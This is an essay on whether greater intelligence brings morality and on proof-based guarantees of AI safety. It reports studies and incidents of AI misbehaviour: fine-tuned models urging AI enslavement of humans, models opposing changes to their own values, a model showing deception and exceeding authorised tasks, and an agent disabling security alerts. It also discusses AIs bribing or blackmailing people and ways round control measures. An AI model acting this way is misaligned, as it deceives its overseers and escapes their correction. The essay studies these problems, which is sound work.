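Defenders reply that people can stop playing chess but cannot stop being agents, since even asking why one should be an agent is something agents do. Enoch objects that being unable to escape an activity doesn't show that its rules deserve respect.

The reply is even weaker for AI. Perhaps humans can't choose whether to be agents, but engineers can choose what they build, and a shmagent might be easier to build or more profitable. Tipler's claim that a program without his ethics would not be an AI has the same problem. Even if he is right, such a program could still be dangerous, because it could do everything an AI can do.

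### Feeling other minds' pain

In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, the philosopher David Pearce argues that nobody can wantonly hurt others while feeling their pain as one's own. He thinks that sociopaths don't fully know that others suffer, even though they seem to know it and not care. By this standard, he says, perhaps all of us are "quasi-sociopaths". Some people with mirror-touch synaesthesia feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone else touched. In Pearce's account, a "full-spectrum" superintelligence would have a far more powerful version of this ability and would understand your feelings better than you do.

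This is partly right. A person who has never been in severe pain is missing a fact about it, and people who learn what others are going through often become kinder. But a being that feels your pain as its own has a reason to make the feeling stop, which is not quite the same as a reason to help you. It could look away, dull its own sensitivity or kill you painlessly. Nurses who are overwhelmed by their patients' distress sometimes become less able to help them.

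A reader, G Gordon Worley III, objected that humans may feel empathy because they model other minds with the same machinery they use for themselves. A superintelligence might model other minds differently and predict their pain without feeling any. The blog's author agreed that an unconscious AI could take over the world, but replied that it would not be a full-spectrum intelligence because it would not understand every subjective point of view. This reply protects Pearce's claim by limiting it to full-spectrum intelligences. Pearce himself says that an unconscious program on an ordinary digital computer could fill the world with bliss or misery without understanding what it was doing.

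Pearce also does not promise that full-spectrum superintelligence would be friendly to humans. He doubts that it would want "omnivorous killer apes" like us to keep living in our present form. It might turn our matter and energy into a "blissful smart angel" instead. He may think this would be good for us, but many people would see it as being replaced.

### Moral convergence under self-improvement

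A single act of reflection may not make an AI moral, but self-improvement could involve thousands. Häggström, following a suggestion by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, pictures an AI's changing goals as a path through the space of all possible goals. The path can end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, while every path ends at the correct morality if the "tall order" is true. There may instead be a limited number of end points, so that the result depends on the AI's initial goals.

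A toy example shows the difference. Let w be the weight that an AI gives to human welfare, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as it should). Suppose that each redesign halves the distance between w and 1. An AI that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and w approaches 1 from any other starting point too, which is moral convergence. Now suppose instead that each redesign doubles the distance between w and 0.5, until w reaches one end of the scale. An AI that starts at 0.6 moves to 0.7, 0.9 and then 1, but one that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.3, 0.1 and then 0. The AI's values settle after a few redesigns in both cases, so the fact that they settle does not show that they are correct.

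The hypothesis of moral convergence needs the first pattern and an explanation of why better reasoning would produce it. Scientists often converge because experiments expose their mistakes. But giving too little weight to human welfare may never cause an AI to make a false prediction that an experiment could expose.

Each version of an AI might also approve of the next even if the first would not approve of the last. If every redesign gives human welfare 2% less weight than the one before, each change looks minor, but only 13% of the original weight remains after 100 redesigns. Chalmers thinks even an AI that tries to preserve its values might lose some of them. In a crisis, for example, it might have to create a powerful successor with no time to get the successor's values right.

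People who predict what superintelligent minds will believe tend to predict that the minds will agree with them. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan suggested that such minds would go beyond our present philosophical puzzles. Chalmers noted that they seemed to end up with the Buddhist and Wittgensteinian views that Shanahan liked, and joked that by the same reasoning they would certainly be dualists, like Chalmers. Tipler, a physicist, expects AIs to have the virtues of a good physicist, and Pearce expects them to share his concern for all sentient beings.

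### Values in more capable models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether the values of language models become more alike as the models become more capable. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They then worked out a utility, or value, for each outcome. In their method, each outcome x has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

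P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses the better outcome 84% of the time.

More capable models had more consistent preferences. The largest ones preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of the triples tested. When answering open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, they named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Models that scored higher on a widely used test of general knowledge also had utilities more similar to one another.

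Mazeika and colleagues think the models' values probably grew more alike because the models learned from much of the same text. Two students who use the same textbook will also agree more as they learn it better, including about its mistakes. A better test of convergence would be to train models on very different texts, with different values, and see whether the models still grew more alike.

Some of the values the study found were also hard to defend. GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones, and its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. On the positive side, more capable models were generally more opposed to gaining power by force, with some exceptions. But they were also more opposed to future changes in their own values, as Häggström's paperclip maximiser would be. The study did not find that models actually resist such changes.

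These are answers to hypothetical questions, and a model may act differently from how it answers. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about whether AI systems have values at all.

If Railton is right, changing a model's values for the worse should damage its intelligence. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The examples did not mention ethics. On a set of unrelated questions, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave none. When the training examples made clear that the user wanted flawed code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared.

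The trained model still wrote coherent answers, which is evidence against Railton's view, though coherence is only a rough measure of intelligence. The experiment also suggests that a model's values depend on one another, since training it to do one bad thing affected its behaviour in general. This connection could help people as well as harm them. For example, Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its political bias decreased even in situations the training had not covered.

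Newer models are not always more honest either. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Tipler might answer that a deceptive model is not a true AI. But models can already choose experiments more efficiently than human experts, so they can do at least part of a scientist's work without the honesty he thinks it requires.

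None of this refutes Kant, because his claim was about fully rational beings and language models are not fully rational. Good behaviour would not prove him right either, because companies train their models to behave well. The evidence is more useful against claims that morality increases gradually with intelligence, since those imply that models should already be behaving more morally as they become more intelligent, even without being trained to. Morality might instead appear only above some very high level of intelligence, but nobody knows what that level is, and an AI could be dangerous long before reaching it.

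## From facts about nature to claims about what is good

An AI with the goal of doing the right thing would still have to find out what the right thing was. Some writers, including Hall, expect science to provide the answer. Voss accused Hall of confusing description with prescription. Critics who make this accusation often cite David Hume and G. E. Moore without distinguishing their arguments. Hume asked whether claims about what ought to be follow from claims about what is, and Moore asked what the word "good" means.

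### Hume on "is" and "ought"

Critics cite a passage from Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*, Book III, Part I (1740). Hume noticed that writers on morality begin with facts about God or human affairs, stated with "is", and then suddenly start using "ought" in every sentence. Since "ought" expresses a new relation, he wanted them to explain how it could follow from other relations that are "entirely different from it".

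Even if AIs will soon run power stations better than people do, it doesn't follow that people ought to hand the power stations over. It would follow if whoever can run a power station best ought to be in charge of it, but that premise is normative, and no amount of data about power stations will establish it. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior pointed out trivial exceptions to the rule that facts alone can't imply an "ought". For example, "grass is green" implies "either grass is green or you ought to obey every computer", but this gives nobody a reason to obey a computer.

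One of Hume's examples fits the debate about AI well. An oak drops an acorn, which grows into a tree that overshadows the oak and kills it. The young tree has destroyed the thing that produced it, just as someone who murders a parent has, but nobody blames the tree. Hume concludes that the wrongness of the murder cannot lie in that relation. He answers the objection that the murderer chose to kill by saying that a choice is only a different cause of the same relation. This seems too quick, because most people think that choice makes a moral difference.

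Hume's next argument also covers choices. He says that if you examine every fact about a deliberate murder, including the killer's motives and thoughts, you will not find the vice until you look into yourself and find a feeling of disapproval.

Hume also denies that virtue is the same as what is natural. If "natural" means "not miraculous", vice is as natural as virtue. If it means "common", heroism is as unnatural as extreme brutality. And if it means "not artificial", no action is natural, because people act on purpose.

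### Moore's open question

Moore set out his argument in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether pleasure is good would be as pointless as asking whether pleasure is pleasant. But people do ask whether pleasure is good, and they understand the question even when they disagree about the answer. Moore thought the same objection applied to any other definition, so he concluded that "good" cannot be defined. He called the attempt to define it as some other property the "naturalistic fallacy".

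Moore accepted that all good things might have some other property in common. All yellow things affect light in a certain way, but "yellow" does not mean that effect, and people recognised yellow long before they knew about light waves.

If "good" meant "fit", you could infer from "these bacteria are fit" that they are good, without the gap in reasoning that Hume objected to. A critic would need Moore's argument to attack the definition. The power station argument does not define "good", so only Hume's point applies to it. Moore's argument even counts against Hume, who thought that when you call an action vicious, you mean only that you feel blame towards it. In his next chapter, *Naturalistic Ethics*, Moore replies to views of this kind that one can always ask whether the feeling itself is good.

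The weakness of Moore's argument is that a question can be open simply because people don't know the answer. For centuries nobody knew that water was H₂O, and anyone could have doubted it without misunderstanding the word "water". Moore therefore shows at most that "good" and "fit" differ in meaning. Goodness and fitness might still be the same thing, but anyone who thinks so needs evidence, as chemists did for water.

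### Spencer and Huxley on evolution

The philosopher Herbert Spencer tried to connect ethics with evolution in *The Data of Ethics* (1879). In the chapter *Good and Bad Conduct*, he starts from how people ordinarily use the word "good". A good knife cuts, and a good jump achieves what the jumper intended. He reasons that good conduct likewise achieves its ends, which are to preserve one's own life, bring up children and help other people to live fully. He argues that evolution produces conduct that achieves these ends more and more effectively, and concludes that what we call good conduct is "the relatively more evolved conduct".

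He then admits that he has assumed life is worth living, and in saying so openly he was more careful than many later writers. If life brought more misery than happiness, conduct that prolonged it would be bad, and evolution would have been a mistake. So Spencer needs to show both that pleasure is what makes life good and that life contains more pleasure than pain, and the theory of evolution establishes neither.

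Moore acknowledges in *Naturalistic Ethics* that Spencer's main view is about pleasure, but he finds it muddled. Spencer treats more life as better as long as life is pleasant on the whole. But if only pleasure matters, more life is not always better, because a smaller population can have more pleasure in total. For example, 100,000 people with 20 units of pleasure each have two million units, twice as many as a million people with one unit each.

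Moore also grants that more evolved things may be better. But to find out, you would first have to work out what is better, and then you would have little need for evolution as a guide. He adds that people can make the same mistake with any science. His example from physics is John Tyndall, who recommended that people conform to the laws of matter, more than a century before the effective accelerationists.

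The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's most famous defender, attacked evolutionary ethics in a lecture in 1893. In a letter the following year, reproduced in *Letters and Diary 1894*, he wrote that evolution explains how morality arose but denied that it can serve as an ethical principle. He thought people confused these two questions. His main reason, given in *Evolution and Ethics*, is that evolution produced our immoral feelings too, so "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist."

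Huxley blamed part of the confusion on the word "fittest", which suggests "best". He pointed out that if the northern hemisphere became cold enough, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red.

Huxley also claimed that society makes ethical progress by "combating" the cosmic process. Neither this claim nor Spencer's conclusion follows from evolution, but Huxley did not pretend that his did. He started from the premise that people have a duty to make things better when they can. His opposition between ethics and nature seems too sharp, because humans are part of nature and evolved the capacity for kindness as well as cruelty. The philosopher John Dewey argued in an 1898 article, also called *Evolution and Ethics*, that Huxley did not strictly maintain this opposition in his own lecture.

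### Pernar's definition of good

In *Benevolence*, Stefan Pernar, a corporate security officer at Siemens in China, tried to derive a goal for a self-improving AI from natural selection. His argument runs as follows:

1. Eating feels good because people who did not enjoy overeating when they had the chance were less likely to survive the winter. Selection did not decide that eating was good. It left behind those who enjoyed it.
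2. Moral beliefs are similar. People can believe almost anything, depending on where and when they were born, and selection weeds out unfit beliefs. What people call good is whatever set of beliefs has not yet died out, so "good is what is left".
3. An AI told to "do good" could interpret this as "increase fitness". To become fitter, it might convert all available matter and energy into computronium, meaning matter arranged to do as much computing as possible.
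4. Telling the AI to "do good toward humanity" would not solve the problem, because it might convert the solar system into computronium to protect humanity from alien AIs.
5. The AI's goal should therefore be "good is what is human". Pernar explains this as treating individual humans as if they were already maximally fit. The AI would give each person an environment that suited all their genes and beliefs, and they would live in permanent bliss.
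6. People would suffer from knowing that they could no longer grow, which for Pernar means becoming fitter. The AI should allow them to grow and gradually expose them to selection again. In the end they would want to merge with the AI, because it would be the fittest thing they knew.

Pernar's final rule is that the AI should minimise involuntary human suffering and direct any unavoidable suffering towards growth. If people choose to suffer in order to grow, the AI should reward them with at least as much joy. He admits that this future does "not sound appealing from a human perspective", and suggests making growth optional.

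The definition of good in step 2 does not follow from the facts before it. Selection may explain why people believe that kindness is good without making it true that good is whatever survives selection. Selection may also help explain why people believe that fire is hot, but the temperature of a fire does not depend on which beliefs survive. The definition is also ambiguous, because "whatever survives" could mean what is fit or what is left, and luck can make these differ. If a volcano kills the fitter of two lizard species, either species could count as the better one, depending on which meaning is used.

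In steps 3 and 4, Pernar looks for a way to prevent the AI from converting everything into computronium. But he defines good as what is left, so if only computronium is left, that outcome is good. He is right to want to prevent it, but his definition gives him no reason to, so he must already care about humans. He also cannot have derived "good is what is human" from selection, since he says that humans are not necessarily fitter than cockroaches, which tolerate radiation better and might outlast us in a nuclear war.

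The rule about reducing suffering does not follow from natural selection. Pernar describes suffering as an alarm that warns people when they enter a state that made their ancestors less likely to pass on their genes. On this account, suffering should be left alone when it is useful, as when pain keeps people from walking on a broken leg. A better reason to reduce suffering is that it is bad for whoever is suffering, but this is a moral premise that has nothing to do with fitness.

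Pernar relies on a third value, respect for what people want. He says the AI must not trick people into thinking they are growing, because this would violate their "coherent extrapolated volition". The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this term for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be.

These additions improve the goal but conflict with the theory. Pernar believes that an AI that doesn't keep making itself fitter will eventually lose its place to one that does. A guardian AI that used energy on human comfort would have less for competing with a ruthless rival. If the rival won, it would be good by Pernar's definition. His final rule also isn't safe by itself, because an AI could reduce human suffering to zero by painlessly killing everyone in their sleep.

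Vidal claims less than Pernar does. In *The Beginning and the End*, he says he takes inspiration from scientific theories rather than deducing moral theorems from them. He notes that evolutionary ethics treats survival as the highest value, and asks "survival of what?" His answer is the evolutionary process itself, which he wants to continue forever. But evolution could continue without humans, so an AI that shared this value might replace us with something that evolved faster.

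### Moral facts as natural facts

Naturalist moral realists think goodness could be a natural property in the way water is H₂O, even though the meaning of the word "good" does not reveal this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Moore held instead that goodness is distinct from all the properties science studies.

In a naturalist account from 1988, the philosopher Richard Boyd suggested that goodness is a cluster of things that meet important human needs and tend to support one another, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life. If he is right, people can learn about goodness partly through observation, for example by comparing how well different institutions meet these needs. Some natural facts would already be moral facts, so people would not have to cross a gap from one to the other.

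Boyd's cluster is a much better candidate than fitness or entropy production, because it has something to do with what makes people's lives go well. But it doesn't support the idea that nature will bring about good outcomes on its own, since friendship, for example, could become rarer over time. An AI that understood the cluster also might not promote it, because, as Hume wrote, knowing virtue is different from conforming the will to it.

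Another difficulty is that AIs might use the word "good" for something else. In the early 1990s the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined a planet whose inhabitants use moral words to guide their choices, as we do, but apply them in response to different natural properties. If "good" worked like "water", we and they would be talking about different things. Yet we would seem to disagree with them about what to do. Suppose a society of AIs used "good" for whatever kept AIs running. They might say truthfully, in their own language, that it was good to dismantle a city for parts. The city's residents would want to say the AIs were wrong, and a theory that treats "good" like "water" makes this disagreement hard to explain.

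### Morality defined by its function

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt defines morality by its function, which is "to suppress or regulate selfishness and make cooperative social life possible". Waser adopts this as an aim for AI. He believes an agent's intentions provide the new relation that Hume asked for. An agent cannot decide what to do next from facts alone, but if it intends to make cooperation possible, it can use facts to work out how.

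This works for an agent that has the intention, just as someone who wants to cut bread can find out which knives are good. But a good poison is one that kills quickly, and this gives nobody a reason to poison anyone. An AI that did not want cooperative social life could accept Haidt's definition and conclude that it had no use for morality. Haidt warned in *The Righteous Mind* (2012) that his definition was descriptive, and that anyone who used it as a normative one would have to rate fascist societies and cults highly if they achieved a lot of cooperation.

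The definition also does not specify who has to be included in the society. Waser wants to measure an action's morality by its effect on other individuals' ability to achieve goals such as survival, efficiency and self-improvement, without giving biological minds priority over artificial ones. Suppose a plan would benefit 100 AIs by 3 points each and harm 20 people by 10 points each. An AI that simply added up the scores would get 300 − 200 = 100 and go ahead. Waser argues that saving humanity no matter how much it harmed other civilisations would be selfish and immoral. He may be right, but his standard would not guarantee human safety even if every AI followed it.

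### Conditional oughts

"If you want your tomatoes to grow, you ought to water them" is a conditional ought. It means little more than that tomatoes need water, so facts can support it without any moral premise. Hume had no objection to this kind of reasoning. He thought people could use reason to learn that something they want exists or how to get it, and that this could influence their conduct. The claim that an AI should treat people well if it wants to survive is also a conditional ought, as long as "should" means only that this would help it survive.

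A conditional "ought" gives no direction to an agent that lacks the relevant aim. "If you want people to flourish, don't cover their farmland with data centres" gives a paperclip maximiser no reason to spare the farmland. If the maximiser wanted to get rid of people, it might find it useful to know that they need farmland.

Sharing the aim also doesn't turn the advice into a moral requirement. A poisoner who wants to kill someone ought to use a large enough dose, in the sense that a smaller one won't work, but morally the poisoner ought not to poison anyone. An AI that wanted to eliminate humanity could do so while following every relevant conditional ought.

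Conditional oughts are still useful to people who already want humanity to survive. If research shows that a certain way of building AI is likely to kill everyone, they have a good reason to avoid it, and they don't need to derive the value of human life from physics or biology first. But then the aim comes from people, and a good outcome depends on what they decide to build.

### Whether selection undermines moral beliefs

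Pernar argues that because selection shaped our sense of good and bad, good is whatever selection leaves. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street starts from much the same fact but argues against realism, the view that some things are valuable regardless of what anyone thinks or feels about them. If selection has had a huge influence on what people value, realists have to explain how that influence relates to independent truths about value.

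One option is to say that evolutionary selection has no relation to the truth about what is good. It would then be an extraordinary coincidence if selection had led people to that truth. Street compares relying on selection to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine your course. If selection settled ten independent yes-or-no questions about value by the equivalent of a coin toss, the chance of getting them all right would be 1 in 1,024.

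The other option is that selection favoured people who could recognise moral truths. Street considers this scientifically implausible, because there is a simpler explanation. People who believed they should look after their children tended to do so, and more of their children survived. This would have happened whether or not the belief was true. Darwin had already imagined how different moral beliefs might have evolved. He wrote in *The Descent of Man* that if people lived like honeybees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

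Street concludes that truths about value depend on the attitudes of those who value things. If so, an AI with sufficiently different attitudes might value paperclips more than people without being mistaken. Her argument also casts doubt on moral claims an AI might make. If developers reward a model for moral answers they approve of, the reward can explain those answers whether or not they are true. Agreement among several such models would then be weak evidence that their answers are true.

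Realists have defended both options. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the second, that selection favoured people who recognised moral truths, by arguing that the three main objections to it are flawed. This option becomes more plausible if moral facts are natural facts of the kind Boyd describes. If goodness consists partly in meeting human needs, people who noticed what met those needs may have lived together more successfully, just as people who noticed where water was were less likely to die of thirst. But selection would probably have made them more attentive to the needs of their own group than to those of outsiders, so even on this view our moral sense would be unreliable in places.

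Enoch explains how selection could lead people to true moral beliefs without directly favouring knowledge of moral truth. He assumes that survival is usually good. Selection encourages beliefs that help people survive, including the belief that survival is good, so it is no great coincidence if many of those beliefs are true. But selection would have inclined Enoch to believe that survival is good even if it were not. He can reply that any test of a basic human ability has to assume something, since nobody could check their eyesight without trusting some of their senses. This defence is reasonable, but it does not show how to derive the value of survival from science.

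*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes another common reply, that Street's argument would prove too much. Selection also shaped people's judgements about what counts as a good reason to believe something. According to this reply, if Street has refuted realism about reasons for action, she has also refuted realism about reasons for belief, including the reasons to believe in evolution. The two cases may differ, though. Someone who reasoned badly about whether a lion was nearby could easily have been killed, so it is fairly clear why selection would favour sound reasoning about lions. It is harder to see how being wrong about whether distant strangers mattered would have affected someone's survival.

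*Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's form of realism works without a tracking relation and so avoids Street's dilemma, but that it runs into another version of the problem.

A successful reply to Street would not save Pernar's definition. If selection has given us reliable moral beliefs, those beliefs are evidence against it, because most people believe it would be terrible to kill everyone and fill the solar system with computers, however fit the computers were. If our moral beliefs are unreliable, he cannot use them to show that fitness is good.

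### What Tipler and the accelerationists leave out

Tipler must assume that the survival of life is good even if no humans survive in order to call the singularity good. The accelerationists must assume that people ought to help bring about whatever the laws of physics make more likely.

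## What physical laws can guarantee about safety

Whether people will still be alive in 2100 is a question of fact, and nearly everyone already wants the answer to be yes. An argument that AI will be safe for humans therefore does not have to derive an "ought" from an "is". The laws of physics could guarantee safety even if they cannot establish that anything is good.

Physical laws can guarantee safety in a few cases. Mars is never closer to the Earth than about 55 million kilometres, and nothing travels faster than light, which takes at least three minutes to cover that distance. An AI on Mars, however intelligent, therefore cannot harm anyone on Earth in the next three minutes unless it has equipment or helpers closer to us or has already sent something our way. This offers little comfort, but it is a real guarantee because it specifies who is safe (everyone on Earth), for how long (three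 minutes) and under which conditions.

### What a guarantee would have to specify

Arguments that nature will make AI safe usually leave open whether humans will survive, or how many. Tipler's argument is about the survival of "life", which might not include any humans. Even if humanity were guaranteed to survive, nearly everyone could die, as long as a few thousand people lived on.

The length of the period matters because small risks add up. If an AI has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, its chance of avoiding one is about 90% over a century and 37% over a thousand years.

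The conditions on a safety guarantee matter most when an AI can change. The guarantee might hold only while the AI runs on certain computers, or while nobody alters its program. A self-improving AI alters its own program, so a guarantee for the first version is worth little unless it also covers the later ones.

### Laws that allow disasters

In *Beyond the Reach of God* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what a universe looks like when only its laws determine what happens. His example is the Game of Life, a simulated universe invented by the mathematician John Conway. It is a grid in which each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. At every step, a cell with three living neighbours becomes or stays alive, a cell with two stays as it was, and all other cells die or stay dead. Three living cells in a row alternate forever between a row and a column. Two living cells on their own die at the next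 step, because each has only one living neighbour, and the grid stays empty.

The Game of Life can carry out any computation, so a large enough grid could in principle contain beings that think and suffer. Their fate would depend only on the rules and the previous pattern. A tyrant could torture innocent people and live happily to the end, since the rules "contain no specification of a utility function" and nobody checks each step for fairness. Yudkowsky believes we live in such a universe.

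He admits that he once felt, without putting it into words, that human extinction was not allowed. He thinks many atheists have similar feelings about democracy or technology, which they trust never to lead to anything really terrible. He asks them what would prevent such an outcome.

The thought experiment does not prove that the laws of our universe allow human extinction, because physical laws do rule some things out, such as perpetual motion machines, and a grid with different rules might never become empty. The history of life is better evidence. More than 99% of all the species that ever lived are extinct, and none of those extinctions broke a law of physics. Physicists know of no law that conserves the number of people in the way that energy and electric charge are conserved.

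Yudkowsky thinks people can "build some guardrails" out of matter that obeys physical laws, even though they cannot change the laws themselves.

### Machines that cannot break the rules

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose guardrails of this kind. They point out that an AI cannot do what is impossible or prove a false theorem, no matter how intelligent it becomes. If engineers could make dangerous actions impossible for a machine, its goals would not matter. The proposal has four main parts:

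1. **Specification.** People, with help from AI, write down exactly what the system must or must not do.
2. **Model.** Engineers describe the hardware, its surroundings and the abilities of possible attackers in mathematical terms.
3. **Proof.** An AI writes a program and a proof that the program will meet the specification if the model is accurate.
4. **Checker.** A small program that people have written and understand checks every step of the proof. The hardware refuses to run any program whose proof fails.

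Suppose that a drone must never fly past a fence 1,000 metres away. According to the model, the drone flies at up to 20 metres per second and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs at most 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. A controller checks the drone's position ten times a second and makes it brake if it has flown more than 958 metres. A drone that has flown 958 metres or less at one check will have flown at most 960 by the next, and it can still stop without passing the fence. This proof is complete, and it holds however intelligent the AI on board is and whatever its goals are, provided that the AI cannot override the controller.

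Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the program and the proof, but not the checker. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy, and one widely used checker is only 300 lines long. People could therefore accept a proof from an AI they did not trust, without having to understand it. This could also cover self-improvement, because the hardware would require a new proof before running each new version.

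Today's leading AIs are neural networks, which Tegmark and Omohundro consider too messy to prove much about. They want to use neural networks to discover how to do things, then translate what the networks have learned into ordinary code. Nobody has yet done this for a large language model.

Another proposal is to protect dangerous equipment directly. For example, a DNA synthesis machine could be built to make only what has been proven safe, so it wouldn't produce a virus that an AI had designed for a terrorist. Chips could also be built to stop working without a steady supply of digital tokens, so that a regulator could shut down an AI by withholding them.

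Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proving safety is probably the only way to keep control of very powerful AI. They rely on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any statement true in every situation that fits a set of assumptions can be proved from those assumptions. If no proof of safety exists, some situation that fits the assumptions is unsafe, and a powerful AI may find it.

But a proof can exist without anyone being able to find it. A one-kilobyte memory has about 10^2,466 possible states, far too many to check one by one. The unsafe situation may also be impossible for a reason missing from the assumptions. If the model left out the drone's ability to brake, nobody could prove that the drone would stay inside the fence, even if it always did. The argument is a good reason to want proofs, but it does not show that every system without one will fail.

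### Whether a specification can capture safety

The drone could obey its specification and still crash into a child ten metres from where it took off. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that nobody can yet state "Don't harm humans" formally. They reply that simpler specifications would still be valuable, such as one that prevents anyone from accessing a computer without valid credentials.

Even a simple specification can fail to capture what safety requires. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code that was supposed to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A lock that provably opened only for the correct code would not have stopped someone who guessed it. They also expect AIs to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail people, and a password obtained that way would still be valid.

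Preventing harm may be easier to specify than a good final goal, which Tegmark could not find in 2014, but it is still difficult. A rule against cutting people would forbid surgery. An exception for patients who consent would require a definition of consent that excludes people whom the AI has deceived. A rule that nobody may be physically injured would allow an AI to lock everyone in a padded room. People choosing between such rules have to decide what they want protection from and what they would give up for it. Choosing the right specification is therefore partly a moral question, unlike the purely factual question of whether a machine meets it.

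An AI agent can easily misread an ordinary instruction. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2015) argues that no set of rules, however well drafted, can adequately describe human values, and that AIs should learn them statistically instead. Even if an AI learned them well, the specification would be an estimate, and a proof that the AI met it would be only as reliable as that estimate.

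A specification can also be impossible to meet. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that complete control of AI is impossible, partly by imagining that someone orders an AI to disobey. Obeying this order would mean disobeying it, and vice versa. The example shows that no machine can follow every conceivable order, so designers should not specify complete obedience. A machine that ignored this order could still be perfectly safe.

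### Whether the model matches the world

The proof about the drone also depends on the model it uses. If a strong tailwind reduced the drone's braking to 4 metres per second every second, it would need up to 50 metres to stop and could end up 10 metres past the fence. The proof would still be correct, because it covers only the case where the drone brakes as the model describes.

Winds are easy to add to a model once somebody has thought of them, but attackers look for things that nobody has thought of. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack in which someone adds a tiny hidden capacitor to a computer chip. Each use of a rare instruction charges the capacitor a little, until it gives the attacker access. The chip's published design could still be flawless, because it doesn't include the capacitor. They list related open challenges, including how to limit the errors in a mathematical description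 of a physical device, detect every possible kind of tampering and know that a sensor's readings are accurate.

The laws in the model could turn out to be wrong too. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who objects that a safety proof based on current physics might no longer apply once physicists revise their theories. This seems a minor worry for a drone, whose stopping distance would hardly change under a new theory of gravity, but it matters more for an AI that might discover new physics before its builders do.

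Hibbard objects to relying on a model because people may not be able to understand the part of the world where the harm occurs. He compares a self-driving car with an imaginary AI that talks to billions of customers. The car's model of the world contains roads, cyclists and traffic lights. Its engineers understand all of these, so they can specify exactly when it should wait for a cyclist. The other AI learns how billions of people influence one another, and no human could understand its model of society. If its owner tells it to maximise profits, it might manipulate people in ways its designers could not have described in advance. Tegmark and Omohundro say that people need to understand only the specification and the checker, but in this case people might not know what to put in the specification.

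Even a perfect proof covers only the machines that carry it. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that a safe AI cannot make the whole world safe, because someone could copy the program, remove the safeguards and distribute the result, or build an unsafe AI independently. Tegmark and Omohundro answer that governments should require all sufficiently powerful hardware to reject programs without proofs. This might work, but the guarantee would then depend on every government enforcing the rule and on nobody using older chips, not on the laws of physics alone.

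### A proof of 17 million lines

When Tegmark and Omohundro published their proposal, AI was not yet good enough at finding proofs, but they expected it soon would be. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. He found it with Claude in about six weeks. He wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and it is 17,374,215 lines long, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

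Nobody could read all of this, and Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge himself does not yet understand every argument in it. But HeadTopics reports that one checker accepted the proof in under 28 minutes and another in just over three. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's checker in several languages because different versions are unlikely to share a bug. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The checks also used a copy of the proof that could not run malicious code hidden in the original.

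An AI found a proof that was too long for people to read, yet people could rely on it without trusting the AI. This strongly supports one part of Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal. Proofs about programs use the same kind of logic, and Lean's developers originally designed it to verify software. However, if a program has a flaw that violates its specification, no correct proof of its safety exists, and somebody has to rewrite the program before an AI can prove it safe.

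The specification was also unusually easy in this case, because the Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one sentence and every term in it has an exact definition. The hypothesis is that every number at which the zeta function (a particular function of complex numbers) equals zero, apart from the negative even integers, has real part ½. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already described a formal version in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, so people had agreed on what to prove before Claude proved it.

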